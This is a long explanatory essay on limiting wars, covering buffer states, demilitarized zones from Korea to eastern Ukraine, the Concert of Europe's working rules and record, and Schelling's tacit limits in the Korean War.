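Fazal's account and the model seem to contradict each other because they start from opposite assumptions about conquest. Fazal's rivals fear that whoever takes the buffer will grow stronger. In the example where Borland survives, the taker grows weaker, so Ardia does best by waiting even if it expects Cassia to attack, and there is no race to take the buffer. If Fazal is right about why buffers die, conquering a buffer has often strengthened the conqueror, or at least governments have often thought it would.

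Territorial disputes might explain Fazal's finding, in which case lying between rivals would add no danger of its own. Two states that both claim the land between them are likely to become rivals, which makes any state on that land a buffer, and they are also likely to invade that state.

Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, tested this objection on a much larger set of cases. Lemke counts as a state any political body that controls a populated territory, which adds "territorial contenders" that other governments do not recognize, such as Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) found strong support for the idea that buffers are especially likely to die, and none for the explanation based on territorial disputes. Buffers were also more likely to lose the wars they fought, which helps explain why fewer survived.

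Lemke defines state death broadly. As Gleditsch points out, the definition includes cases where a territorial contender replaces a government, which many scholars would call regime change. The retest therefore supports Fazal's general claim, but with a somewhat different measure of state death.

Fazal also found that states almost stopped dying through conquest and occupation after 1945. Fazal's *State Death* credits a norm against conquest backed by the United States, and warns that states may start to die violently again if American power or preferences change. Lemke is less sure about the norm. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers only the developing world, found that survival improved after 1945 among territorial contenders but not among sovereign states, which the norm was supposed to protect.

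According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory* shows that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small, targeted seizures of land have continued. A buffer state today is therefore probably more likely to lose a province than to be conquered entirely.

None of these studies directly measures whether buffers keep their neighbors from fighting each other. A buffer could prevent war between its neighbors for decades and still lose its independence. Efremova argues in *Small States in Great Power Politics* (2019) that small states in this position can sometimes ease the rivalry around them. To test whether buffers have this effect, researchers would need to compare rivals separated by a buffer with equally hostile rivals that share a border, and such pairs are hard to find.

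### When a buffer becomes a vacuum

In *Buffer zones* (2017), Menon and Snyder study the history of buffer zones to learn when they calm a region and when they fail. They ask whether a buffer builds confidence or creates a power vacuum, which depends a good deal on the buffer state itself.

If the buffer has a working government that stays independent of both rivals, each rival can see that the other is holding back. Austria came close to this after 1955. With each year that passed without foreign troops in Vienna, Washington and Moscow had a little more reason to think the arrangement suited the other side.

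In a weak or divided buffer state, local factions look abroad for money and weapons. A rival power that refuses to help risks a takeover by the other side's clients, so it sends advisers, and the other side then does the same. Both governments may be acting out of fear. Laos followed this pattern after 1962.

Snyder later wrote in Boston Review that Ukraine had none of the features of the successful buffers in the 2017 study. When he and Menon published that study, five years before Russia invaded, they worried that fear on both sides and entanglement with local clients could draw NATO and Russia into a damaging struggle over Ukraine.

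Outsiders can agree to keep their troops out of a buffer state, but they cannot easily give it a united population or a government that people obey. Abdur Rahman built a strong Afghan state partly with British money and guns, and he did it by brutally crushing one revolt after another.

### What an empty strip of land can do

A demilitarized zone requires less of the people in the middle than a buffer state does, since few or none of them need to govern anything. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026) describes the purpose of such zones. Bosack used to negotiate with the North Korean army for the UN Command, the American-led force that helps enforce the Korean armistice.

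The first use of a demilitarized zone is to stop either side from massing troops at the boundary for a new attack. A wider zone gives more warning of one. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel kept Egypt's main forces in the western Sinai, more than 100 kilometers from the Israeli border, so an Egyptian armored division would have had to cross a desert in full view to attack. The Korean zone is only 4 kilometers wide, and without the mines a tank could cross it in minutes. Its width alone gives very little warning, but any large unit that enters has broken the rules, whatever its government says.

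Warning can also make a war more likely. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, which it had kept lightly defended for a decade, and told the UN peacekeepers there to leave. Israel mobilized over the next three weeks and then struck first.

Demilitarized zones also prevent accidents. Thailand and Cambodia agreed to a ceasefire on December 27, 2025. Bosack recounts that ten days later an explosion injured a Thai soldier near the border, and Cambodia blamed the careless firing of a weapon. The incident threatened to undo the agreement. With several kilometers between the two armies, the same mistake would probably have hurt nobody on the other side.

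Finally, a zone makes violations easier to recognize. Observers may disagree about why a battalion has moved closer to the front, but they can quickly establish whether it is inside a zone that bans soldiers. A zone works only if both sides leave it, because a strip held by one army does not keep the two apart. In Good Authority, Fortna pointed out that the "buffer zones" in a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas were not demilitarized, because Israeli forces would occupy them.

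### Do zones help peace to last?

The best-known evidence comes from *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003), which examined how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. It uses a method closely related to Fazal's to estimate how each term of a ceasefire changes the risk of renewed war.

Stronger agreements led to longer peace. Demilitarized zones helped, as did explicit guarantees by outside states, peacekeepers, and joint commissions where the two sides could settle disputes. Bosack cites this study for the claim that a demilitarized zone can cut the risk of renewed fighting by 90%. This is a relative reduction, so if a ceasefire had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the zone would lower it to about 1%.

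Selection bias could explain this too, if enemies who are tired of fighting find it easier to agree on a zone. Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, and how strong the two sides were. She also found, in *Peace Time*, that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace looked most difficult. If so, the comparison is more likely to understate the value of strong agreements than to exaggerate it.

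The direction of the finding seems more reliable than the 90% figure. The study covers only a few dozen ceasefires, so a handful of cases can change the result a lot. Agreements with a demilitarized zone also often contain other strong terms, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the benefit comes from the zone.

These studies are also about preventing a second war between the same two sides, which is a different problem from keeping bystanders out of the first. The two problems are related because each new war gives outsiders another chance to join.

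### Korea, the Rhineland and eastern Ukraine

Fortna contrasts Korea, where peace has held despite constant tension, with India and Pakistan, where it has often broken down. The Korean armistice of July 1953 drew a line across the peninsula and required each side to pull back 2 kilometers from it, creating a demilitarized zone about 240 kilometers long. It also set up a commission of officers from both sides to deal with violations.

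Both sides have broken the rules many times. They built fortified guard posts inside the zone, North Korea dug tunnels under it, and clashes in and around it killed several hundred people in the late 1960s. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a tree in the Joint Security Area, the small part of the zone where guards from both sides mixed freely. The United States sent a heavily protected team to cut the tree down, and North Korea expressed regret. The two sides then divided the area along the demarcation line so that their guards would no longer mix.

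Two earlier and later zones failed for almost opposite reasons.

| | Rhineland, 1919–36 | Korea, since 1953 | Eastern Ukraine, 2014–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to pull back | Germany only | Both sides | Both sides, mainly their heavy weapons |
| Was the zone clearly defined? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could anyone assign blame? | Yes, and the violation was obvious | A joint commission could investigate, but it often deadlocked | The monitors had no mandate to do so |
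| What an attacker could expect | French action, which never came | War with South Korea and the United States | No set penalty |
| Result | German troops returned without a fight | No return to full-scale war | Years of shelling, then a full invasion |

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned German troops and fortifications west of the Rhine and for 50 kilometers east of it. On March 7, 1936, Hitler sent in troops. The violation was clearly deliberate, and France had the stronger army, but its leaders would not act without Britain, and Britain did not think the matter worth a war. The zone had restricted only Germany, so many people in Britain felt that the Germans were merely taking back their own land. Germany then fortified its western border, which made it harder for France to help Czechoslovakia or Poland.

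The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 were supposed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine between Ukrainian and Russian-backed forces. They included a security zone without heavy weapons, but *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) found that the agreements did not define the zone's coordinates. International monitors could record a violation but had no mandate to say who was responsible. The agreements also contained no way to settle disputes over incidents and no penalties for violations. The monitors recorded roughly 400,000 violations in 2017 alone.

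Better drafting might have reduced the shelling, but it would probably not have prevented the invasion of February 2022. Charap and colleagues note that the agreements did not address the security concerns behind Russia's intervention, so Russia had little incentive to comply. Russia also attacked from the north, through Belarus and across its own border, where no zone existed. Satellite images had shown its troops gathering for months.

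Korea's zone had clearer rules than Ukraine's and stronger forces behind it than the Rhineland's. American troops have stayed in South Korea since the armistice, under a defense treaty signed in 1953, and a new war would have been a disaster for the North. These forces might well have kept the peace without a demilitarized zone. The zone itself probably kept the many small incidents from growing into a larger conflict that neither side wanted.

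### Watching a zone with drones

Charap and colleagues recommend demilitarized zones along the front in any ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, perhaps much wider than past ones because weapons have improved. The front was about 3,300 kilometers long in mid-2025. Guarding it with as many peacekeepers per kilometer as past missions had would take roughly 330,000, which is impossible. A monitoring mission would have to rely heavily on drones, cameras, satellites and other remote sensors, with AI to help sort the data.

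South Korea also wants to use more uncrewed and AI systems in its zone, and Bosack sees advantages in this. Drones can fly over the zone's estimated two million mines and unexploded shells. Machines can also replace soldiers on patrol, so fewer people from the two sides come close enough to shoot at each other.

But the technology can also cause the incidents the zone is meant to prevent. A drone that loses contact with its operator may fly across the boundary, and an AI system may mistake a farmer for a soldier. Many ceasefire agreements predate such machines. If one side thinks an agreement permits only what it lists, it may treat every new drone as a violation, including those the other side uses to monitor compliance.

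Each side may also assume that the other's sensors are there to prepare an attack and respond by sending in more of its own, which could leave both less secure. Charap and colleagues propose that a neutral monitoring mission have its own sensors, so that it does not depend on either army's reports. They also want interference with those sensors to count as a ceasefire violation.

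## The Concert of Europe

Buffer states and empty zones keep armies apart, but they do little to stop a distant great power that wants to influence someone else's war. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia tried to handle this by meeting before any of them acted. They began the Concert of Europe by agreeing to hold regular talks on threats to the peace, and in 1818 they admitted France, which they had fought on and off for two decades.

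The Concert had no headquarters, staff or charter. The fixed meetings lapsed after 1822, and governments then met when a crisis arose. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 congresses and conferences, most of them meetings of ambassadors.

### How it differed from an alliance

In a balance of power, states stop a strong rival by combining against it. Members of an alliance promise to help one another against an outsider. Under collective security, every member has a duty to resist any aggressor.

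The Concert included the states most likely to cause trouble, so the others could press them from inside the group. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, calls this "grouping". A government that wanted to act alone risked its standing with all the others, who usually offered it a part in a joint solution. The others could still threaten war. The wartime alliance against France remained in force, and its members quietly renewed it in 1818 while admitting France to the Concert.

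No state promised to fight for the peace settlement. Slantchev (2005) recounts in *Territory and Commitment* that the British delegates at the 1818 congress explained that any state could act against a breach of the treaties, alone or with others, but none had to. Slantchev thinks this made enforcement more credible because it left enforcement to the states with the most at stake.

### The working rules

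The members never wrote all their rules down in one place, so historians have pieced them together from treaties and from what governments did. Elrod (1976), in *The Concert of Europe*, argued that these shared assumptions and procedures peacefully restrained the great powers between 1815 and 1854. The members did break each of the rules at times.

| Rule | A case in which it held | A case in which it failed |
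|---|---|---|
| Consult the others before acting alone | Russia put off a war with the Ottoman Empire in 1821 | France sent troops into Belgium in 1831 before asking |
| Make no territorial change without the others' consent | The five powers agreed on Belgium's separation from the Netherlands | Austria annexed the Free City of Cracow in 1846 over British and French protests |
| Do not humiliate a great power | The other four brought France back into the Concert in 1841 | The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea |
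| Restrain your own allies | Prussia would not join Russia in putting down the Belgian revolt in 1830 | Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in July 1914 |
| Give up any gains in advance | Britain, France and Russia did so over Greece in 1827 | France took Savoy and Nice in 1860 after fighting in Italy |

The powers' promises to take nothing when they intervened probably did the most to keep wars small. If every intervening power makes such a promise, bystanders who believe it have less to fear from staying out and no spoils to hope for by joining.

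Meeting in one place also saved time. Five governments could all hear from one another at a single conference, whereas talking in pairs would take ten meetings, as Lindley (2004) points out in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*.

No member had a veto. According to *The Concert of Europe* (Müller, 2019), a power that disagreed but had little at stake could stand aside while the others went ahead. The majority could also put pressure on a member that broke the rules. Their methods ranged from joint notes and mediation to naval demonstrations and, in extreme cases, armed intervention.

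### The Greek revolt, 1821–32

In 1821 the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans retaliated with massacres and interfered with Russian shipping. Russia, which was Orthodox like Greece, sent an ultimatum and prepared for war. Britain and Austria could not stop it by force, so their foreign ministers, Lord Castlereagh and Prince Metternich, appealed to Tsar Alexander I's attachment to the Concert. He decided to keep negotiating. *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (Rendall, 2006), which draws on Russian archives, cites an internal report of 1826 that says he feared damaging Russia's relations with the other powers and helping revolutionaries, and hoped to win the allies' cooperation.

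Consultation kept Russia out of the war for several years, and the Greeks bore most of the harm. The powers refused to receive a Greek representative at their congress in Verona. In 1825 the Sultan's Egyptian vassal, Mehemet Ali, sent an army that nearly crushed the revolt.

Alexander died that December, and his successor, Nicholas I, was less patient. Britain feared that Russia would act alone, so it chose to act with Russia. In April 1826 the two agreed to seek self-government for Greece under the Sultan, and in July 1827 France joined them in a treaty. The three promised to seek no territory, exclusive influence or commercial advantage. They also agreed to impose an armistice if either side refused one, but they left it unclear how much force their fleets could use. In October the allied ships entered the bay of Navarino, where the Turkish and Egyptian fleet lay at anchor. Shooting broke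 out, and within hours the allies had destroyed most of that fleet. Slantchev attributes the battle to confusion rather than a plan.

The Sultan responded by declaring holy war on Russia, and Russia attacked in April 1828. By late summer 1829 its troops were approaching Constantinople. The Russian foreign minister, Count Nesselrode, told the commanding general that the British and French envoys in the city could do "very little harm". Nicholas made peace anyway. His advisers thought a weak Ottoman neighbor suited Russia better than whatever might replace it. Nesselrode also feared that toppling the empire would eventually unite the other powers against Russia and start a general war.

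The Concert did not prevent a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, but no other great power entered it on the Ottoman side. Russia showed limited restraint, taking some land on its Asian frontier with the Ottomans. Britain, France and Russia made Greece independent and gave it a Bavarian prince as king, having ruled out members of their own royal families.

### The Near Eastern crisis, 1839–41

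In 1839 the Sultan tried to retake Syria from Mehemet Ali, who had conquered it earlier in the decade. The Sultan's army lost in June, he died a few days later, and his fleet defected to Egypt. In July the ambassadors of all five powers sent the Ottoman government a joint note asking it to settle nothing without them.

The five powers wanted the Ottoman Empire to survive but disagreed about how much Mehemet Ali should keep. France, his patron, wanted him to keep Syria, while Britain wanted him to leave. Russia sided with Britain, and Austria and Prussia followed. After a year of fruitless talks, the other four powers signed a convention with the Ottomans in London on July 15, 1840, and told France two days later. Mehemet Ali could keep Egypt for his family and southern Syria for his lifetime if he accepted within ten days. After that, the offer would cover only Egypt, and after another ten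 days the Sultan could withdraw it.

Many in France took this as an insult and demanded war on the Rhine and in Italy. The prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, began to rearm, hoping to frighten the others into concessions. He knew this was risky, and warned in August that a quarrel between a few British and French ships could start a war. British and Austrian forces landed in Syria in September, and Mehemet Ali's position there soon collapsed. King Louis-Philippe refused to lead France into "a struggle of one against four". According to one minister, France would have needed eight or nine months to prepare for war. The king forced Thiers out in October.

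Schroeder credits Austria and Prussia with helping France back down honorably. In July 1841 France joined the other four powers in a convention that closed the straits at Constantinople to foreign warships in peacetime. Mehemet Ali gave up Syria and kept Egypt.

Schroeder reads the crisis as a dispute over leadership of the Concert that was settled by group pressure. Slantchev sees it as a French test of the other powers' resolve, and Rendall thinks the balance of power clearly decided the outcome. These readings overlap a good deal, since the group's strength made its pressure effective. It also helped that the four powers had committed themselves publicly before France had to decide whether to fight, so Louis-Philippe knew how many enemies he would face.

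### Why the Concert failed to stop the Crimean War

The Crimean War grew out of a quarrel between France and Russia over the rights of Catholic and Orthodox clergy at Christian holy places in the Ottoman Empire. Russia also demanded a formal right to protect the Sultan's Orthodox subjects. In July 1853 it occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman-ruled principalities on the Danube, to make the Sultan agree.

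At first the Concert responded much as it had before. Envoys from Austria, Britain, France and Prussia met in Vienna and drafted a note for the Sultan to send to the tsar. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government wanted changes, which Russia refused. A leaked document then suggested that Russia read the note as granting the right of protection it had wanted, and Britain and France abandoned the note. The Ottomans declared war in October. Britain and France joined them in March 1854, after the Russian navy destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope.

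In 1827 and 1840 the powers had been willing to impose their terms. In 1853 Britain and France would not force the Sultan to sign, and with their fleets nearby he had little reason to give way. Slantchev puts much of the blame on the French emperor, Napoleon III, who wanted to break up a settlement that constrained France. The Ottoman lands were a good place to try, because the settlement of 1815 did not cover them. The blog Defence-in-Depth instead blames Britain, arguing that Britain did not want a diplomatic solution because it meant to destroy Russian sea power before Russia could threaten the route to India.

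Lascurettes traces the failure to the revolutions of 1848, which drove Metternich from office and brought in leaders who had less experience of the Concert and had to worry more about public opinion. Nicholas also misjudged Austria. He had helped it crush a Hungarian revolt in 1849 and expected its support.

### Austria's part, and why the war stayed limited

Austria's army never fought in the war, although Austria is sometimes listed among Russia's enemies. In June 1854 it demanded that Russia leave the two principalities. Russia could not take on another enemy, so it withdrew that summer, and Austrian troops moved in. Austria signed an alliance with Britain and France in December, and a year later it threatened to turn against Russia unless the tsar accepted peace terms. It still did not declare war, partly because its own territory would probably have become the main battlefield.

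The Austrian occupation put a third army between the Russians and the Ottomans on the Danube. The British and French troops sent to defend the Ottomans now had nobody to fight there, so they sailed across the Black Sea to attack the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in the Crimea. The fighting therefore stayed mostly at the edges of Europe. Prussia remained neutral, and Sardinia was the only other state to send an army. Even so, at least half a million people died, most of them from disease.

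Müller credits the Concert with containing the wars of this period. Austria's fear of becoming the battlefield may be enough to explain why the Crimean War stayed contained. But the powers also kept negotiating in Vienna during the war, which gave Austria a reason to put off fighting and gave the belligerents terms for ending the war.

The peace of 1856 damaged the Concert badly. Russia had done more than any other continental power to uphold the settlement of 1815, but after losing the right to keep a Black Sea fleet, it wanted to overturn the new settlement. Austria had offended both sides and had no great-power ally when it fought France in Italy three years later. EHNE nevertheless treats the Paris peace congress as the Concert's high point. Lascurettes thinks the Concert's most important principle, that the powers would settle Europe's territorial questions together, had gradually disappeared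 by then.

### The record from 1815 to 1914

Europe had no general war between 1815 and 1914. Its great powers did not fight one another from 1815 to 1854 or from 1871 to 1914. Schroeder counts five great-power wars between 1854 and 1871, and these were the main four.

| War | Great powers that fought | Other main belligerents | Great powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean War, 1853–56 | Britain and France against Russia | Ottoman Empire, Sardinia | Austria, Prussia |
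| War in Italy, 1859 | France against Austria | Sardinia | Britain, Prussia, Russia |
| Austro-Prussian War, 1866 | Prussia against Austria | Italy, and German states on both sides | Britain, France, Russia |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | Prussia against France | Other German states | Austria-Hungary, Britain, Russia |

All four stayed well short of a general war, though Bismarck's diplomacy deserves much of the credit for the last two. According to research that Müller cites, the Concert met most often between 1849 and 1869, so frequent meetings are a better sign of trouble than of success.

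Lascurettes finds that wars in Europe were rarer, shorter and less deadly in the nineteenth century than in the one before or the one after. The data he uses show no European state disappearing between 1815 and 1859. That count must leave out the Free City of Cracow, but the contrast is still large with the eighteenth century, when Poland's neighbors divided up the whole country.

After 1871 the powers held more conferences, mainly on the Balkans and on colonies. The last met in London in 1912 and 1913 and helped keep the great powers out of the two Balkan Wars. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed another conference, but Germany refused. EHNE links this failure to the standing alliances that Bismarck had begun to build. The older Concert had relied on coalitions formed for each crisis. By 1914 most of the powers had chosen sides in advance, so it was much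 harder for them to restrain an ally.

### What kept the peace?

Europe had two long periods of peace with wars between them, and exhaustion after the Napoleonic Wars fits only part of this pattern. Slantchev notes that other great wars, including those that ended in 1648 and 1763, did not make governments give up force. France invaded Spain in 1823 and Russia attacked the Ottomans in 1828, so the powers were still able to fight. Exhaustion also cannot explain the peace after 1871, which followed fairly short wars.

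Another suggestion is that the powers took their rivalry outside Europe and fought there instead. They did conquer a lot of territory, including Algeria and the Caucasus. But colonial rivalry had helped cause European wars in the eighteenth century. Schroeder credits the new system with keeping colonial rivalry largely separate from European conflicts for much of the nineteenth. When they did mix, as in the Crimean War, rivalry beyond the area covered by the settlement helped destroy the peace in Europe.

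### Restraint that paid

Jervis (1985) argued in *From Balance to Concert* that concerts tend to form after a large war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. Such a war makes fighting look more harmful and leaves the victors with unusually close ties, and both changes make cooperation more attractive.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first change works. Suppose a power gets 3 if it and its rival both hold back, and 4 if it seizes land while the rival holds back, so it is tempted to seize the land. If the seizure also carries a one-in-five chance of a general war in which the power would lose 10, the expected payoff from seizing the land falls to 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and holding back is better. Each power must also expect the other to hold back, and in Jervis's account regular meetings help by making cheating harder to hide.

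The victors' ties were weaker than this account suggests. Within months of occupying Paris in 1814, they were quarreling over Poland and Saxony. On January 3, 1815, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty against Prussia and Russia with France, the enemy they had all just beaten. The account's other claim, that states saw war as more damaging, is more convincing, but that perception should have faded as memories of the fighting did.

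### New rules or old interests?

Schroeder thinks decades of war had taught European leaders that expansion did not make them secure, so they accepted limits on how they competed. They still struggled for influence in Spain, Italy and the Balkans, but no longer tried to eliminate a rival or take its land. Alexander's restraint in 1821 fits this view well, but a leader who has accepted new rules often behaves just like one who has calculated the risks. Slantchev thinks the evidence for such a deep change is weak.

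Slantchev's own explanation is based on how the settlement divided territory. The negotiators at Vienna gave each power roughly what it could have won by fighting, which in Fearon's terms put the settlement inside the bargaining range. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, Britain 255,000, Austria 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000. Russia got most of the Polish territory it wanted, and Britain kept its captured naval bases and got a friendly state in the Low Countries, so both were satisfied. France and Prussia had more reason to want changes, but any land they might seize mattered to some group of states strong enough to stop them.

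Two crises over the duchy of Schleswig offer a rough test. In 1848 Prussia sent troops to help a revolt there against Denmark. Russia, with British and French support, warned Prussia off, and Prussia agreed to an armistice. By the war of 1864 Russia had stopped enforcing the settlement, and Denmark lost the duchy. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1864 Prussia also had Austria on its side and Bismarck in charge.

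Korina Kagan called the Concert a myth. She examined the Eastern crises of 1821–41 and found the great powers pursuing their own interests as usual. Lindley quotes her conclusion that believers in international institutions have lost their strongest example in security.

Rendall's evidence supports part of this. In 1830 Russia wanted to put down the Belgian revolt but held back, largely because France would have resisted, Britain would not help, and the road to Belgium ran through Prussia. In 1833 Russian troops landed near Constantinople to protect the Sultan from Mehemet Ali. They left within months, partly because Russian officials feared uniting Europe against Russia.

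The Russian decision of 1829 is much harder to explain on Kagan's view. The papers Rendall cites show that senior Russian officials expected no immediate resistance if they took Constantinople. They worried about a coalition that might form years later, but a greedier government would probably have taken the city despite that risk. Rendall was arguing mainly against the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who holds that great powers expand whenever they can. Rendall concludes that the balance of power still mattered, but that most of the powers were fairly content and therefore easy to deter.

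*Lindley* stands between Kagan and the Concert's admirers. He compared the Concert's first five crises with the partition of Poland in 1772, when the powers had no such forum. In four of the five, meeting modestly improved what governments knew about one another, which mostly helped them threaten each other more effectively. In the dispute over Saxony, the signatories of the secret treaty revealed it the next day, and Lindley thinks this made Prussia and Russia back down. Rendall points out that Alexander had signaled a compromise before the treaty.

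Of these accounts, Slantchev's best explains when the first peace ended. The powers met more often after 1848, so a shortage of conferences cannot have caused the wars that followed. The larger change was that Russia no longer wanted to defend the settlement. Conferences probably still helped in individual crises by giving a government willing to back down a respectable way to do it.

### Who paid for the peace

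Small states had little say in these decisions. At Vienna the great powers took about half of Saxony from its king, who had been slow to abandon Napoleon. When he protested, their representatives told him that they had come to get his consent and were not asking for his opinion.

In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at Troppau that they could use force against a revolution that threatened other states. Austria restored the king of Naples to full power in 1821, and France did the same for the king of Spain in 1823. Russia crushed a Polish revolt in 1831. Britain rejected the Troppau principle but accepted that Austria could act in Naples, which Britain regarded as part of Austria's sphere. The powers generally stayed out of one another's spheres. This left the rebels to face an empire's army alone, which kept these conflicts small.

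Schroeder argues that the peace did not require so much repression. He separates the rules between states from Metternich's program for governing within them, and thinks the program did lasting harm to the rules. The program blocked reforms that might have prevented the revolutions of 1848, and it made the treaties hated. Belgium and Greece show that the Concert could accept change, but unlike the Poles, both had at least one great power willing to use force on their side.

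Non-Europeans had even less protection. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the powers avoided a clash over Africa by agreeing on rules for colonizing it. Müller notes that they did this at the expense of the people who lived there.

### Proposals for a new concert

Several scholars called for a new concert after the Cold War. Humphreys lists proposals from Richard Rosecrance, Charles and Clifford Kupchan and others between 1989 and 1992 in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*. Skidelsky (2023) argued in *What the Concert of Europe Can Teach Us About Preserving Peace* that the right lessons from the Concert of Europe could help recreate the conditions for a durable peace.

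Lascurettes describes a plan by an international group of scholars that includes him. They scored countries on eight indicators, including population, military spending and contributions to UN peace operations. A country met an indicator if it ranked in the world's top 15 for it. Ten members met at least five: Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The group also outlined versions with 13 and 17 members.

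The UN Security Council already brings great powers together, but five of its members have a veto. Lascurettes thinks a looser body could do better, and suggests that a Prussian veto over Saxony might have ruined the Congress of Vienna. Müller would build on the G20, a forum of large economies. In his plan, the concert would work out agreements among the major powers before the Security Council voted. It would also take up nuclear arms control; the old Concert never managed to limit the arms race before 1914.

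A global concert would be harder to run. Five members form 10 pairs, each with its own quarrels, while ten members form 45 and seventeen form 136. States just below the cutoff would resent their exclusion, and smaller ones would fear deals made without them. CEPA's objection to spheres of influence applies here too. Lascurettes says American leaders would also have to persuade the public to accept compromises with rivals or shield the talks from public opinion, and shielding them is hard to reconcile with democracy.

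If Slantchev is right about the first Concert, a new one would also need its strongest members to accept existing borders. Russia is fighting to change Ukraine's borders, and China claims Taiwan. Regular meetings would not make either government content with the territory it has. But Rendall warns against assuming the worst about a rival's aims. In the early nineteenth century, many Westerners mistook a mostly satisfied Russia for a relentless aggressor, and in 2006 he worried that the West would make the same mistake about China.

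Müller doubted that the leaders of 2019 could establish a concert. He thought it might take a catastrophe on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars to change their minds, but preventing such a catastrophe is the purpose of a concert. A more modest concert may not require a shock that large. Humphreys notes that scholars have also used the word "concert" for the US–Soviet détente of the 1970s and the early G7, and neither began in the aftermath of a great-power war.

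## Unspoken limits and the Korean War

The members of the Concert could meet before any of them acted, but enemies at war often cannot negotiate. In 1950, the United States and communist China did not even have diplomatic relations. Enemies can still observe tacit, or unspoken, limits on the fighting.

The Korean War of 1950–53 is the standard example of unspoken limits, although more than two countries fought in it. Sixteen members of the United Nations sent combat forces to help South Korea, China sent an army to help the North, and Soviet pilots fought in secret. Yet the fighting stayed almost entirely on and around the Korean peninsula, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

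### Agreeing without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) studied this problem by giving people puzzles to solve with a partner they could not talk to. One puzzle has two commanders who each want as much land as possible but don't want a battle. Each must send troops to a line on the same map without knowing the other's orders. If the lines overlap or leave a large gap, the armies clash. Roughly two-thirds of the players on each side drew their line along the map's only river. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a battle.

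The river was a focal point, an option that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out. The map also had several roads, so neither commander could know which road the other would pick.

A focal point can favor one side. In another puzzle, players A and B each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both chose tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If their choices differed, neither got anything. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's chose heads. Against those A's, a B would average about $1.45 by choosing heads and only $0.82 by choosing tails. A government may likewise accept a boundary it dislikes because it has no way to propose a better one that the enemy would recognize.

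These were informal questionnaires with small samples and no military stakes. Schelling thought the limits in Korea, and the absence of poison gas from Second World War battlefields, were better evidence that real enemies could do this.

### Why "none" holds better than "some"

Schelling argued that tacit limits have to be based on differences in kind. Both sides in the Second World War could understand "no gas" without discussing it. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and two enemies guessing separately would probably have answered differently.

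A difference in kind also makes a violation easier to recognize. Suppose Cassia is helping Borland against Ardia, and Ardia will tolerate up to 100 Cassian advisers in Borland. Ardia's spies can count them only to within 20, so if they count 115, the true number could be anywhere from 95 to 135. If Ardia retaliates, it may start a fight over a counting error, and if it does nothing, Cassia may send more. If the limit were zero, capturing a single adviser would be enough to prove a violation.

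The last advantage is that each side knows how hard it would be to find another stopping place. An army can convince its enemy that it will stand at a river, but once it has retreated a kilometer past the river, it has no obvious reason to stop at the second kilometer. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. Once a government has used one on a bridge, a second target will look almost as good as the first.

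An absolute limit can survive a mistake. On October 8, 1950, two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield about 60 miles north of the Korean border because of a navigation error, according to Korean War Educator. The United States punished the pilots, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate.

Governments may not want to agree on limits before a war. Schelling pointed out that the United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons if it expected the fighting to stay limited. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to refuse any preparation for a limited war, even though it would badly need limits if a war began.

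### The line that failed

The 38th parallel had divided Korea since 1945, when Soviet troops occupied the north and American troops the south. North Korea invaded across it on June 25, 1950. An American-led UN force under General Douglas MacArthur held on around the southern port of Pusan, landed behind the North Koreans at Inchon in September, and retook Seoul. It then had to decide whether to stop at the parallel.

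China tried to stop the advance with warnings. On October 1 its premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said publicly that China would not stand idle if its neighbor was invaded. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) printed the statement the next day beside the news that South Korean troops had already crossed. On October 3 Zhou told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would send troops if American forces crossed but not if only South Koreans did. Acting Secretary of State Webb passed this warning on to American embassies two days later in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), and American troops crossed within the week.

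About 80,000 Chinese soldiers entered Korea between October 14 and November 1 without the Americans noticing, according to the US Army history in Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. The Chinese attacked in late October, then broke off contact for about three weeks. MacArthur resumed his advance toward the Chinese border on November 24. A much larger Chinese attack then drove his forces out of North Korea.

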